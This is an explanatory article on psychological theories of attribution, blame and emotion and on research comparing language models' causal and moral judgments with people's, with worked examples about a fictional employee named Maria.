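# How People Attribute, Judge and Explain Events, and the Use of These Accounts in Language Models and Explainable AI

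## How people explain events, and what it means to build this into a machine

In psychology, attribution is the judgment that a behaviour or an outcome has a particular cause. People make such judgments all day, mostly without noticing, and psychologists have studied how they do it since the middle of the twentieth century. Computer scientists have since taken up this research, partly to find out whether AI systems judge events as people do, and partly to give people better explanations of those systems' outputs.

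Suppose Maria owed her team a report on Friday and delivered it on Monday. The sales figures she needed had reached her only on Thursday evening, and her manager had sent her to a training day on Friday. In everyday conversation, people mix up four questions about a case like this.

The delay was presumably caused by the late figures and the training day. It shows very little about Maria if she has been punctual for two years, but rather more if this is her fourth late report since spring. Whether she is to blame depends on facts the causal story leaves out, such as whether she knew on Tuesday that the figures would be late and told nobody. How she should explain the delay depends on who is asking. A client may need to hear about the figures, but her manager already knows about them, ordered the training day, and probably wants to hear why she didn't ask for more time.

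Judgments of cause, responsibility and blame can differ. *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a wedding guest who slips and knocks over the cake. He caused the damage, and people might conclude that he is clumsy, but nobody would conclude that he is vindictive. To be responsible for an outcome, in the sense of being answerable for it, a person must have played some part in causing it, but that is not enough. Blame is moral criticism, and a good excuse can reduce it while the person stays answerable. Experimenters therefore ask about these judgments separately. In the studies of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human user and an AI system who both contributed to the hacking of a bank account, then rated each one's causal role,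 blame and ability to foresee the loss.

### Heider's naive psychologist

Research on attribution goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who published *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* in 1958. He proposed that ordinary people are "naive psychologists" who make sense of behaviour using an unwritten theory of what others want, can do, intend and ought to do.

Heider started from the perception of objects. Someone who looks at a house sees the house and not the sunlight that carries its image to the eye, so perception must somehow work back from changing sensations to the stable object behind them. Heider thought that people understand each other in the same way, working back from what a person does to something more stable that would account for it. In 1944 he and his student Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all of them described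 it in terms of fights, love and power. Malle and Ickes (2000) point out in *Fritz Heider* that he had planned the film with a bully and a pair of lovers in mind. His viewers may simply have understood the story he was telling, whereas the usual reading is that they projected minds onto the shapes, as people do with anything that moves.

Later researchers drew most on the 1958 book's distinction between causes in the person and causes in the situation. A *dispositional attribution* explains behaviour by something lasting in the person, for example that Maria is disorganised. A *situational attribution* explains it by the circumstances, for example that the figures came late.

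Malle and Ickes argue that Heider cared more about whether a behaviour was intentional than about whether its cause lay in the person or the situation. These distinctions differ because much unintended behaviour is also caused by the person. If Maria forgot the deadline, the cause lies in her, but she did not intend to be late. If she held the report back to protest against her workload, she was late intentionally. Heider therefore separated "why did she fail?", a question about what produced an outcome, from "why did she do it?", a question about motive. Much of the later research applied the person–situation scheme to both kinds of case and overlooked motives.

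### General rules, single events and causal models

"Late data delays reports" is a claim of general causation, about what tends to produce what. "The late figures delayed this report" names a *token cause*, the cause of one particular event. Knowing the general rule isn't enough to tell what caused a particular delay, because the figures may have been late in a week when Maria was ill and wouldn't have written the report anyway.

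Blame and everyday explanation are mostly about the particular case, a point Alicke and colleagues trace to the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. People investigating a fire in an operating room want to know what started that fire, not the laws that relate oxygen to combustion. The answer is likely to be something unusual, such as a lit cigarette.

Researchers often write down causal knowledge as a *causal model*. It consists of variables, which are the things that can differ from case to case, and rules by which some variables fix others or make them more likely. A small one for Maria's office has two causes (late figures, a training day) and one effect (a late report). Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, use a structure of exactly this shape, with a rule that in this case would read:

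$$P(\text{late report}) = 1-(1-b)(1-m_1)^{C_1}(1-m_2)^{C_2}$$

Here $C_1$ is 1 if the figures come late and 0 if they don't, and $C_2$ does the same for the training day. The strengths $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the chances that each cause, when present, delays the report. $b$ is the chance that something the model leaves out, such as illness or a broken laptop, delays it. If $b$ is 0.1, $m_1$ is 0.8 and $m_2$ is 0.5, the report is late 10% of the time when neither cause is present, 82% of the time with late figures alone, and 91% of the time with both.

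These percentages describe weeks in general, so they don't show which cause was responsible for the delay in the particular week when both were present. Formal definitions of a token cause are meant to identify it by what would have happened if one variable had been different.

### Where the psychology meets the machine

A *language model*, such as a chatbot, is a neural network trained to predict text. An experimenter can give the model Maria's story, ask how much she is to blame, and record the answer, much as a psychologist would with a human participant. Nobody has to program in a causal model of office life, because the way the network handles causes and excuses comes from its training, largely on text that people wrote.

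*Explainable AI* refers to methods that explain to people why an AI system produced an output. If software at Maria's firm forecasts that her project will be late, Maria would like to know what she could change. Her manager wants to know whether to believe the forecast, and the engineer who maintains the software may suspect a bug. All three are asking why the software flagged the project, but a single explanation is unlikely to serve them all.

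Researchers have used the psychology of attribution in three different ways in work on AI. One is to test whether a language model's judgments resemble people's. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 206 short stories from 24 cognitive science papers, collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each from people online, and put the same questions to a range of language models. The original experimenters had deliberately changed a few words in the stories to make an event unusual or a harm unavoidable, so the study could also show which changes affected the answers.

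A theory can also be built into the system as a component or a procedure. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used one prompt that told the language model to consider, before judging a person, whether that person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. They also wrote a program, without a language model, that applied rules from attribution theory to facts that people had already labelled.

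The remaining use of these accounts is to guide the design of explanations that people can use. The psychologist Hilton (1991) argued that causal explanations follow the rules of conversation, so they should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. Builders of explainable AI learned of such advice largely through the computer scientist Tim Miller's survey of explanation research.

Success in one of these uses doesn't guarantee success in the others. An explanation can be clear and relevant and still misstate what happened inside the software. A *faithful* explanation names what produced the output, whether or not it sounds convincing, so asking listeners whether they liked an explanation won't show whether it is faithful.

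### Matching people is not the same as being right

When researchers score a language model against human answers, their aim is descriptive. They want to know whether it judges as people do, whether or not people judge well. Heider took the same attitude to his naive psychologists. *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, by Reisenzein and Rudolph, opens with his statement that psychology must deal with common sense "regardless of whether its assumptions and principles prove valid".

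Some influences on people's causal judgments are clearly not valid. Alicke and colleagues review experiments in which general information about a defendant's bad character led people to blame the defendant more and to see the defendant as more of a cause of the harm. A language model that reproduced this effect would score better when compared with people but would give a jury worse advice. For this reason, Nie and colleagues report "agreement" and avoid the word "accuracy".

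It also matters which people supply the answers. Respondents split so evenly on 75 of Nie and colleagues' 206 stories that the researchers classed those stories as ambiguous. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, kept only the 7,639 questions that two psychology experts labelled the same way. Their benchmark is clean as a result, but its "human judgment" is the judgment of two trained annotators on cases clear enough for them to agree.

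### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *exact agreement*, the share of questions where the language model's answer matches the human one. Yu and colleagues offered four answers (no, low, medium or high responsibility, and the same for blame). The best of the 32 language models they tested, Grok-4.3, matched the human answer on 58% of questions.

Exact agreement counts a small error the same as a large one. *Correlation*, a less strict measure, runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line. If a language model's ratings were always 20 points above people's, the correlation would be 1 even though no ratings matched. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's ρ (rho), does the same calculation on the order of the answers and ignores the distances between them.

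Exact agreement and rank correlation can point in opposite directions. Suppose that people blame the sales office most for the late report, then the manager, then Maria, and that two imaginary language models answer as follows:

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | high | medium | high |
| Manager | medium | low | medium |
| Maria | low | no | high |
| Exact agreement with people | | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
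| Rank correlation with people | | 1 | 0 |

Model A assigns everyone too little blame but ranks them in the right order. Model B gets two answers exactly right but assigns Maria as much blame as the office that caused the trouble. Which model is the better match depends on what the answers are for. A similar pattern appears in real data. Most of the language models that Yu and colleagues tested had higher exact agreement on responsibility than on blame, but higher rank correlation on blame. Grok-4.3's average rank correlation over both was 0.627.

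Researchers use a *probe* to examine what happens inside the network, which none of these measures does. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a yes or a no. Yu and colleagues trained probes to classify hidden states by, for example, whether the person in the story had acted intentionally, then tested them on kinds of story absent from the training set. For intention and duty, the probes were right close to 90% of the time in some of the networks, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance.

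A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, the researchers shifted the hidden state in the direction the probe had found and observed how the answer changed. In all five language models they tested this way, which were small (1 to 8 billion parameters), strengthening the signal for intention or duty at certain middle-to-late layers tended to raise the judged responsibility and blame, and weakening it tended to lower them. This is decent evidence that the models use those two considerations. The results for the other three were less consistent.

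### Similar scores from different processes

Language models with similar average scores can respond differently to the same features of a story. In the study by Nie and colleagues, two of the older models agreed with people about equally often on questions about what caused an outcome. GPT-4 agreed on 43.1% of the stories and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, on 41.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers then estimated how much each feature of a story shifted the answers. People are more likely to call something a cause when it breaks a rule about what one ought to do than when it is merely unusual. GPT-4 showed the same tendency, while text-davinci-003 showed a strong tendency in the opposite direction.

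Dettki and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the same 11 probability questions about two independent causes and a common effect that 48 New York University students had answered. For the best-matching models, the rank correlation with the students' answers reached about 0.85. However, the students and the models all rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, and agreement on that broad pattern can raise a rank correlation considerably.

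The differences appeared in questions that went from effect to cause. In the causal model of Maria's office, if the figures come late one week in five, and a report is late when there was no training day, the chance that the figures were late is 67%. If there was a training day, the chance falls to 29%, because the training day partly explains the delay. Psychologists call this drop, here 38 percentage points, *discounting* or explaining away, and how large it should be depends on the numbers in the model. In the students' answers the drop was only about 10 points, and in most of the language models' answers it was much larger.

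The students were also told that the causes were independent, but when they knew nothing about the effect, they tended to let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other. Most of the language models did not do this. Their answers fitted a causal model in which the stated causes almost entirely determine whether the effect occurs, whereas the students seemed to allow more for unstated causes.

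The students were not necessarily wrong on that last point, because nothing in the questions indicated whether to ignore unmentioned causes, and a real office always has some.

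## Inferring from patterns whether the person or the situation was the cause

Dettki and colleagues told their students which two causes to consider. An observer who sees someone behave oddly usually isn't told the possible causes, and has to infer from the behaviour whether the cause lies in the person or elsewhere. Social psychologists in the 1960s described two ways of doing this, one for a single deliberate choice and one for behaviour seen many times.

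### What one choice reveals

Edward Jones and Keith Davis published their theory of *correspondent inference* in 1965. An inference is correspondent when the same word describes the act and the person, as when someone sees a generous act and concludes that the giver is generous. Jones and Harris (1967) applied the idea to opinions, predicting that listeners would take a statement as the speaker's real attitude if the speaker seemed to have made it freely.

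Jones and Davis argued that observers compare the option a person chose with the ones they rejected. Suppose Maria has two job offers with the same pay, title and commute, but only one would let her work from home. If she takes that one, her reason is fairly obvious. If the jobs also differed in pay, city and manager, she could have made the same choice for any of several reasons. Observers therefore learn most from a choice when the chosen option has few effects that the alternatives lack.

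A choice reveals more about a person when it departs from what people expect. We learn little about Maria if she takes the better-paid of two jobs, because most people would, but we learn a good deal if she accepts a pay cut to work from home. If her firm transferred her, observers should not infer her preferences from the move, though in practice they often do.

### Kelley's three questions

Much behaviour involves no choice. McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, gives the example of Ralph, who trips over Joan's feet while dancing. Ralph rejected no alternatives, so an observer has to look at other dances. In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people attribute an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. This is his *covariation* principle, and in his model observers apply it by asking about three things:

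- *Consensus*: do other people react to Joan in the same way?
- *Distinctiveness*: does Ralph react this way only to Joan, and not to other partners?
- *Consistency*: has Ralph reacted this way to Joan on other occasions?

The answers point to the person (Ralph), the stimulus (Joan, the one he is reacting to) or the circumstances.

| Do others trip over Joan's feet? | Does Ralph trip over other partners? | Has he tripped over Joan before? | Likely cause |
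|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone (low consensus) | Almost all of them (low distinctiveness) | Almost always (high consistency) | Ralph |
| Almost everyone (high) | Hardly any (high) | Almost always (high) | Joan |
| Hardly anyone (low) | Hardly any (high) | Almost never (low) | The circumstances |
| Hardly anyone (low) | Hardly any (high) | Almost always (high) | Ralph and Joan as a pair |
| Almost everyone (high) | Almost all of them (low) | Almost always (high) | Ralph and Joan, each separately |

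Kelley made predictions only for the patterns that point to Ralph alone, Joan alone or the circumstances. McArthur worked out the other two. If Ralph and Joan have trouble only with each other, they dance badly together. If Ralph trips over everyone and everyone trips over Joan, both are clumsy, and either one would be enough to cause a stumble.

"The circumstances" is a vague answer because it can refer to different patterns. In Kelley's pattern, only one man trips, over only one partner and on only one evening, which looks like a chance combination. Textbooks often give a different pattern for circumstances, with high consensus, low distinctiveness and low consistency. In that case everyone trips over everyone on that one evening, probably because the floor has been waxed.

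### McArthur's test and the neglect of other people

McArthur gave 64 Yale undergraduates a questionnaire with 16 short events, such as "John laughs at the comedian". Three statements below each event gave high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, and across the questionnaires she paired every event with all eight combinations. Another 23 students saw the events without the statements. Everyone then attributed each event to the person, the stimulus, the circumstances or some mixture of these.

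The results fit Kelley's main predictions well. When the statements implied that the person was the cause, students named the person in 86% of answers, compared with 24% among students who were told only about the event. When the statements implied that the stimulus was the cause, students named it in 61% of answers, compared with 18%. Students also named the circumstances more often under all four combinations with low consistency.

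However, consistency accounted for 20% of the variation in the students' answers, distinctiveness for 10% and consensus for only 3%. The small effect of consensus is surprising because McArthur had worded it about as strongly as she could ("almost everyone" or "hardly anyone"). When almost everyone reacted to the stimulus in the same way but the person also reacted that way to everything else, the students still named the person alone as the cause in 45% of their answers.

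She suggested that readers already have one piece of consensus information, how they would react themselves, so they learn less from hearing about other people. She also suspected that people generalise more readily from one thing to another than from one person to another. In her data, consensus and distinctiveness affected stimulus attributions equally when the stimulus was a person, but only three of her events had a person as the stimulus.

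Because she gave her students the information, her results show that people can use it but not that they would look for it. In two other studies, she embedded consensus and distinctiveness information in a longer passage without telling participants to use it, and they still did.

### Counting cases

Kelley compared the ordinary observer to a scientist running an analysis of variance, a statistical test of which factors make a difference. He left it unclear what people would actually have to calculate. Cheng and Novick (1990), in *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction*, replaced the analogy with a subtraction:

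$$\Delta P = P(\text{effect given cause}) - P(\text{effect without cause})$$

A factor counts as a cause if the effect is noticeably more common when the factor is present. Suppose that Maria's manager has kept records for 100 weeks:

| | Report late | Report on time | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures late | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Figures on time | 8 | 72 | 0.10 |

Here ΔP is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. If nothing else differs between the two kinds of week, getting the figures on time would cut the risk of a late report by 70 percentage points. If the figures tend to be late in December, when half the office is ill, some of that difference is due to the illness.

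People's ratings of a cause's strength do not follow ΔP exactly. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews evidence that a later measure of Cheng's fits the ratings better. It divides ΔP by the share of cases in which the effect would not have happened anyway. In Maria's office that is 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78, so late figures spoil about 78% of the weeks that would otherwise have gone well. This equals the strength *m* in the causal model of her office. However, ΔP is the right measure for deciding how much to spend on getting the figures sooner.

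Cheng and Novick used a difference between differences to identify causes that work only in combination. To see whether the pairing of Ralph and Joan makes him trip, an observer works out how much more often Ralph trips with Joan than with other partners, then subtracts the same difference for other men. If the other men trip more with Joan by the same amount, the result is zero and the observer has no reason to blame the pairing.

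### Compared with what?

A subtraction is computed over a set of cases, and Cheng and Novick thought experimenters had often misjudged which set their participants were using. Consensus information covers how other men fare with Joan, and distinctiveness and consistency information is about Ralph. None of the three covers how other men fare with other partners.

That gap matters most in the pattern where McArthur's students seemed to go wrong, in which everyone trips over Joan and Ralph trips over everyone. Two readers can accept the same three statements but make different assumptions about how other men dance with other women. Suppose there are ten women at the dance. If a reader assumes that other men trip only over Joan, then Ralph trips in all of his dances and other men in a tenth of theirs, so ΔP for Ralph is 0.9 and naming him as the cause is sensible. If a reader assumes instead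 that everybody trips over everybody, ΔP for Ralph is zero.

To test this, Cheng and Novick wrote 15 problems with no gaps in the information and gave four to each of 91 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They set the events in an imaginary land so that ordinary knowledge would not help. In one problem, Beth says the morning prayer. Everyone else says it too on this occasion, nobody says any other prayer, and on all other occasions everyone says all the prayers. Consensus, distinctiveness and consistency are all high, which in Kelley's model suggests that the prayer is the cause. But the full set of cases suggests that the cause is the combination of this prayer and this occasion. Of the 25 students who had this problem, 84% gave that combination as the main cause, and none named the prayer alone.

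The preference for the person also disappeared. In the three problems with one clear cause, 75% of students correctly picked the person, 80% the stimulus and 85% the occasion. This is good evidence that people can compare proportions without favouring the person when they are given all of them. It is weaker evidence about everyday life, where people have to estimate missing proportions and may do so badly. The model also failed to account for many students' answers. On nine of the problems, an average of 61% of students gave only answers consistent with it.

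*Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, a later paper (Cheng and Novick, 1992), calls the set of cases a person has in mind the *focal set* and argues that context determines it. In the example of the operating room fire, all the operating rooms the investigators have in mind contain oxygen, including those that don't catch fire, so oxygen makes no difference within that set. It does make a difference for someone comparing places with and without oxygen. Hilton and Slugoski had proposed in 1986 that people look for an abnormal condition instead of covariation, but Cheng and Novick regarded this as a special case of their own rule.

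Hidden assumptions may also explain the well-known mistake of seeing an effect where the data show none. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients who took a medicine recovered, and so did 16 of 20 who did not take it. The recovery rate is 80% either way, so ΔP is zero, yet the average participant concludes that the medicine works. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment with similar figures in which participants spontaneously assumed that the untreated patients had been less ill or had stronger immunity. If so, the medicine did help, because it brought sicker patients up to the same recovery rate. However, the participants had no evidence for this assumption, and it let them keep their existing belief.

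### Discounting

Inferring a cause from covariation requires many cases. Kelley also described discounting, which can work with a single case if the observer already knows the possible causes. A simple example shows how much belief in one cause should fall when another turns out to be present.

Suppose Maria's report is late whenever she is ill or her laptop breaks, and never otherwise. Each happens in one week in ten, independently. In 100 typical weeks she is ill and has a broken laptop in 1, is only ill in 9, has only a broken laptop in 9, and has neither problem in 81. The report is late in 19 weeks, and she was ill in 10 of those:

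$$P(\text{ill}\mid\text{late}) = \frac{0.1}{1-0.9^2} = \frac{0.10}{0.19} \approx 0.53$$

So a late report raises the probability that Maria was ill from 0.1 to about 0.53, and raises the probability that the laptop broke by the same amount. Now the manager learns that the laptop did break. It broke in 10 of the 100 weeks, and Maria was ill in 1 of those 10, so the probability of illness falls back to 0.1, but no lower. The broken laptop fully explains the delay, so the delay is no longer evidence that she was ill.

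This depends on either cause being enough by itself to make the report late. If the report were late only when she was ill *and* the laptop broke, a late report would mean both had happened, and confirming that the laptop broke would not make her illness less likely.

People usually adjust their judgements in the right direction, but not far enough. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a test by Morris and Larrick (1995), whose participants read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro. There was a 50% chance that the writer had chosen which side to take. Otherwise, the side had been assigned at random, with equal chances for and against. If one student in five favours Castro and writers who choose their side are sincere, reading the essay should raise the probability that its writer favours Castro from 20% to 43%. Learning that the side was assigned at random should return it to 20%. Participants'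 belief that the writer was pro-Castro fell significantly when they learned this.

Ambuehl and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that people often discount, but typically by less than the calculated amount. Failures to discount seem more common when people read about the probabilities than when they learn them from experience. Time pressure doesn't seem to cause these failures. Even young children discount when the causes are certain. When shown a machine that lights up for some blocks, they become less confident in one of two blocks after seeing that the other works alone.

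### Language models on the same questions

Several of the 11 questions that Dettki and colleagues put to language models call for discounting. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The reader learns the state of one or two of these three variables and rates, from 0 to 100, how likely another is. The questions give no base rates or causal strengths, so no single number is correct, but there is a correct direction for the rating to change when the reader learns more.

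In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, wrongly treated the presence of one cause as evidence *for* the other, even when the effect had occurred. Their rank correlations with the students' answers were 0.46 and 0.37, compared with 0.63 for each of the other two models tested, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) examined a larger set of models and found that 27 of 30 discounted one cause when the other was present.

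Asking a model to reason step by step helped the weaker ones most. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, went from a rank correlation of about 0.34 to 0.845. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at about 0.85 when it gave a number straight away, and gained little or nothing. One likely reason is that better reasoning from the stated rules eventually moves a model's answers away from those of the students, who discounted less than the rules imply. Step-by-step reasoning also slightly reduced discounting in a few models that already discounted well, including GPT-4o.

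In the 2026 study, Dettki and colleagues also replaced meaningful names such as "interest rates" with random ten-character strings, so that the models could not use their knowledge of economics. Separately, they padded the questions with irrelevant text, either dummy Latin or sentences from one of the other topics. With the padding, many models discounted less, and more of them treated independent causes as linked. Reasoning step by step largely restored the discounting. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost identically under all eight combinations of names, padding and prompting, which suggests it was not relying on remembered facts about economies or weather. No people answered the padded or renamed questions, so it is unknown whether the students would have done better.

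A difference in procedure may exaggerate the gap between students and models. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, whereas the models produced a number. If students left the slider near the middle, every change in their answers would look smaller, including the drop from discounting.

Written-out reasoning matters even more when a model has to find the causes itself. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models records of trials with between 3 and 16 candidate variables, exactly two of which determined the outcome by a logical rule. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, was almost always right. DeepSeek V3, which lacked that training, did worse as candidates were added under two of the rules, one where the outcome occurred when exactly one of the two variables was on and one where it occurred when both or neither were. When V3 had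 to answer immediately, its accuracy fell quickly towards chance or zero as candidates were added.

Cheng and Novick's contrasts show why those rules are hard. If each variable is on half the time, independently of the other, the outcome is equally common whether a given variable is on or off, so ΔP is zero for each. Only the contrast for the pair reveals their effect, so checking candidates one at a time will never find it. The models' reasoning also grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of candidates and trials. Hu and colleagues tested no people, and their trials contained no noise, so the study shows that models can do this kind of inference but doesn't show that they do it the way people do.

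### Is it better to reason like the students?

The students' weak discounting may not be an error, since they seemed to allow for unstated causes. The formula for Maria's office shows how much difference that can make. If each cause is present half the time and always produces the effect, and nothing else can produce it, then given that the effect occurred, the first cause has a probability of 100% when the second is absent and 50% when it is present. If each cause instead works only half the time, and unmentioned causes produce the effect 40% of the time, the correct probabilities are 64% and 55%. This nine-point drop is close to the drop of roughly ten points in the students' answers.

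Dettki fitted the formula to the language models' answers. Models that discounted strongly and treated the causes as independent behaved as if unmentioned causes had a strength of 0 to 0.1. For models that discounted weakly or treated the causes as linked, the range was 0.15 to 0.62.

The students' habit of treating independent causes as linked is harder to defend. One stated cause would be evidence for the other if a hidden factor lay behind both, and people do seem to look for such a factor. Unmentioned causes of the effect, however common, don't create that link. Ambuehl and colleagues report an experiment by Park and Sloman about two effects of living in Africa, wearing sunglasses and wearing long sleeves. When strong sunlight was the reason for both, learning that one effect was absent lowered the average estimate of the other from 75.8 to 66.5, even though participants already knew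 that the cause was present. When the sleeves were a protection against malaria, the estimate fell only from 75.1 to 72.0. But similar errors occur with abstract variables, where everyday knowledge doesn't suggest a hidden factor, so at least part of the habit is probably a mistake. Most of the language models avoided it, which looks like an improvement.

The models' approach to discounting works better for a closed problem, such as a puzzle that lists every possible cause. In an office or a clinic, it can lead to overconfidence when someone rules a cause out. A manager who knows there was no training day, but forgets about illness and broken laptops, will be certain that the late figures caused the delay, although the right answer in the example with unmentioned causes was 64%. One sentence in the prompt telling a model to consider causes outside the story might be enough to prevent this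 mistake.

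## How judged causes shape expectations and emotions

The cause people settle on for an event affects what they expect to happen next and how they feel about what happened. The psychologist Bernard Weiner developed the best-known theory of these effects, mainly by studying success and failure at school. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Weiner (1985) argued that the effects depend on a few properties that very different causes can share. For example, a student who blames a failed maths test on low aptitude and an athlete who blames a defeat on lack of height both expect to fail again, because neither cause is likely to change.

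### Four causes and three dimensions

In 1971 Weiner and his colleagues sorted four common explanations of success and failure by *locus* (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person) and *stability* (whether it lasts). Ability is internal and stable, effort is internal and unstable, task difficulty is external and stable, and luck is external and unstable.

These two properties don't separate effort from mood, which are both internal and vary from day to day. But people can decide to try harder, and they usually can't decide to be in a better mood. Weiner therefore added *controllability*, which is whether someone could have changed the cause at will. It differs from locus, since Maria's aptitude for maths is internal but she can't control it. She can't control an examiner's unfair marking either, but the examiner can, so Weiner (2018) argues that researchers have to specify who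 controls the cause.

People can classify the same cause differently. Some think ability is fixed and others think it grows with practice, while some gamblers see luck as a personal trait. A person's expectations and emotions should depend on how they see the cause, whatever it is called.

Weiner reviewed seven studies to check that the dimensions weren't just invented by theorists. In these studies, people rated or sorted causes, and researchers looked for the properties behind their answers. Nearly all the studies found locus, and most found stability and something like control. The dimensions overlap in practice because many internal causes are personality traits, which people also see as stable.

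### One failed exam

Suppose Maria fails an accounting exam. She will probably be sad or frustrated whatever the reason, because in Weiner's theory these emotions are reactions to the outcome itself. Her other emotions depend on what she believes caused the failure.

| Cause, as Maria sees it | Locus | Stable? | Controllable? | Next time she expects | Further emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has no aptitude for accounting | Internal | Yes | No | To fail | Shame, hopelessness, lower self-esteem |
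| She hardly studied this time | Internal | No | By her | Perhaps to pass | Guilt, lower self-esteem |
| The exam is always very hard | External | Yes | Not by her | To fail | Hopelessness |
| She guessed and was unlucky | External | No | No | Perhaps to pass | Hope |
| The examiner marked her unfairly | External | If she will have the same examiner | By the examiner | Depends on the examiner | Anger |

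The stability of the cause determines what she expects, and that expectation makes her hopeful or hopeless. Locus affects her self-esteem. If she had passed, it would also affect her pride, because she could be proud of a mark she had earned but not of one the teacher gave to everybody.

Controllability separates guilt from shame. It also affects how other people react: they tend to pity Maria if she lacks aptitude and to be angry if she didn't study. (It is one of the conditions for blaming her, too.)

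Weiner called the links between dimensions and emotions "general laws" but conceded that they have exceptions. For example, people sometimes feel guilty about things they weren't responsible for, or don't feel grateful for help. Similarly, flu on the day of the exam is internal and uncontrollable, like low aptitude, but it probably wouldn't make Maria ashamed.

### Does stability or locus change expectations?

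People usually become more confident of succeeding again after a success at a task of skill, but after a win at a game of chance their confidence changes little or even falls. In 1966 the psychologist Julian Rotter attributed this difference to locus, since skill is internal to the person and luck is external. But skill is also more stable than luck, so the comparison can't show whether locus or stability explains the difference.

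Weiner thought that people's expectations depend on how stable they judge a cause to be, and listed twelve studies in support. In six, people did a task or read about one, then explained the result and predicted the next. In the other six, the experimenters supplied the cause. In all twelve, people who saw the cause as stable were more confident that the result would recur. Weiner admitted that none of the studies was conclusive, and four of the six in which experimenters supplied the cause used hypothetical cases. In real classrooms, locus and controllability have sometimes predicted students' expectations better than stability did.

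The theory also fits some behaviour outside the classroom. People asking strangers to donate blood persisted longer after a refusal if they blamed a poor approach rather than an inability to persuade. Customers who thought a product had failed because the company was bad wanted a refund, while those who suspected one bad shipment preferred a replacement.

Some training programmes teach students who blame their failures on low ability to blame lack of effort instead. These students then persist longer when they fail, which seems to support the theory. However, lack of effort differs from low ability in both stability and controllability, so the students may be working harder because they now feel guilt rather than shame. Weiner raised this possibility himself and noted that the researchers had not looked at emotions.

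### Tests of emotion and helping

In Weiner's early studies of emotion, participants either imagined a student who had passed or failed for a given reason and rated what the student would feel, or recalled a success or failure of their own and described their feelings. The ratings of imagined students may reflect only what people believe about emotions. In a survey by James Averill, people described occasions when they had been angry. In 59% of these, they thought someone had acted voluntarily and without justification, and another 28% involved an avoidable accident. These reports are closer to real anger than ratings of an imagined student, though angry people may also look for someone to accuse. Weiner accepted that emotions can influence judgments of cause. For example, if adults pity a boy who plays baseball badly, he may conclude that he has no talent.

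The theory predicts that people will feel pity and help when they think someone's need was unavoidable, but feel angry and refuse when they think it was avoidable. In a field experiment on a subway, passengers were more likely to help a man who fell if he seemed ill than if he seemed drunk, though fear of the drunk man may also explain the difference. In other studies, students were more willing to lend their notes to a classmate with an eye problem than to one who had skipped class for the beach. Another field study, *Attributional style moderates the impact of causal controllability information on helping behavior*, also found that people gave more help when the need was not the person's own fault, but how much more depended on whether the helper generally saw misfortune as people's own doing.

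Rudolph, Roesch and colleagues (2004), in *A meta‐analytic review of help giving and aggression from an attributional perspective*, pooled 64 studies with more than 12,000 participants to test whether judged causes lead to emotions, and emotions to behaviour. Sympathy and anger strongly predicted helping. But when participants rate the cause, their feelings and their willingness to help in one sitting, the ratings don't show which came first.

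*Revisiting stigma attributions and reactions to stigma* (2022) repeated a 1988 study by Weiner and colleagues, using a plan that reviewers had assessed in advance. As in the original study, the 804 American participants saw mental and behavioural stigmas as more controllable than physical ones, and responded to them with less sympathy, more anger and less willingness to help. The differences were large, but participants only reported what they would do and did not have to help anyone.

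### Appraisal theory

Judging a cause is only one part of evaluating an event. In *appraisal theory*, emotions follow from how people evaluate what an event means for them, including whether it is pleasant, expected or good for their goals, and whether they can cope with it. The same event can therefore affect people differently. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) gives the example of a poor exam result, which saddens a student who sees it as a personal failure and motivates one who sees it as a chance to improve.

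In *The Attributional Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Reisenzein (2014) classifies Weiner's theory as an appraisal theory that focuses on complex emotions such as guilt, pity and gratitude, which require beliefs about causes and responsibility. In a broader appraisal theory, Klaus Scherer describes a series of checks people make on an event: how relevant it is, what it implies, whether they can cope with it, and how it fits their norms.

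The most explicit rules come from Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who published *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* in 1988. A few of them are enough to deal with Maria's exam:

- An event that is undesirable for me causes distress.
- Disapproval of someone else's action is reproach, and disapproval of my own is shame.
- Distress together with reproach for the action that led to it makes anger. Distress together with shame makes remorse.

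Failing the exam is undesirable for Maria, so she feels distress. If she also thinks she failed because the examiner marked her unfairly, she is angry. If she thinks only that the exam was hard, she has no action to disapprove of, so she feels distress but not anger.

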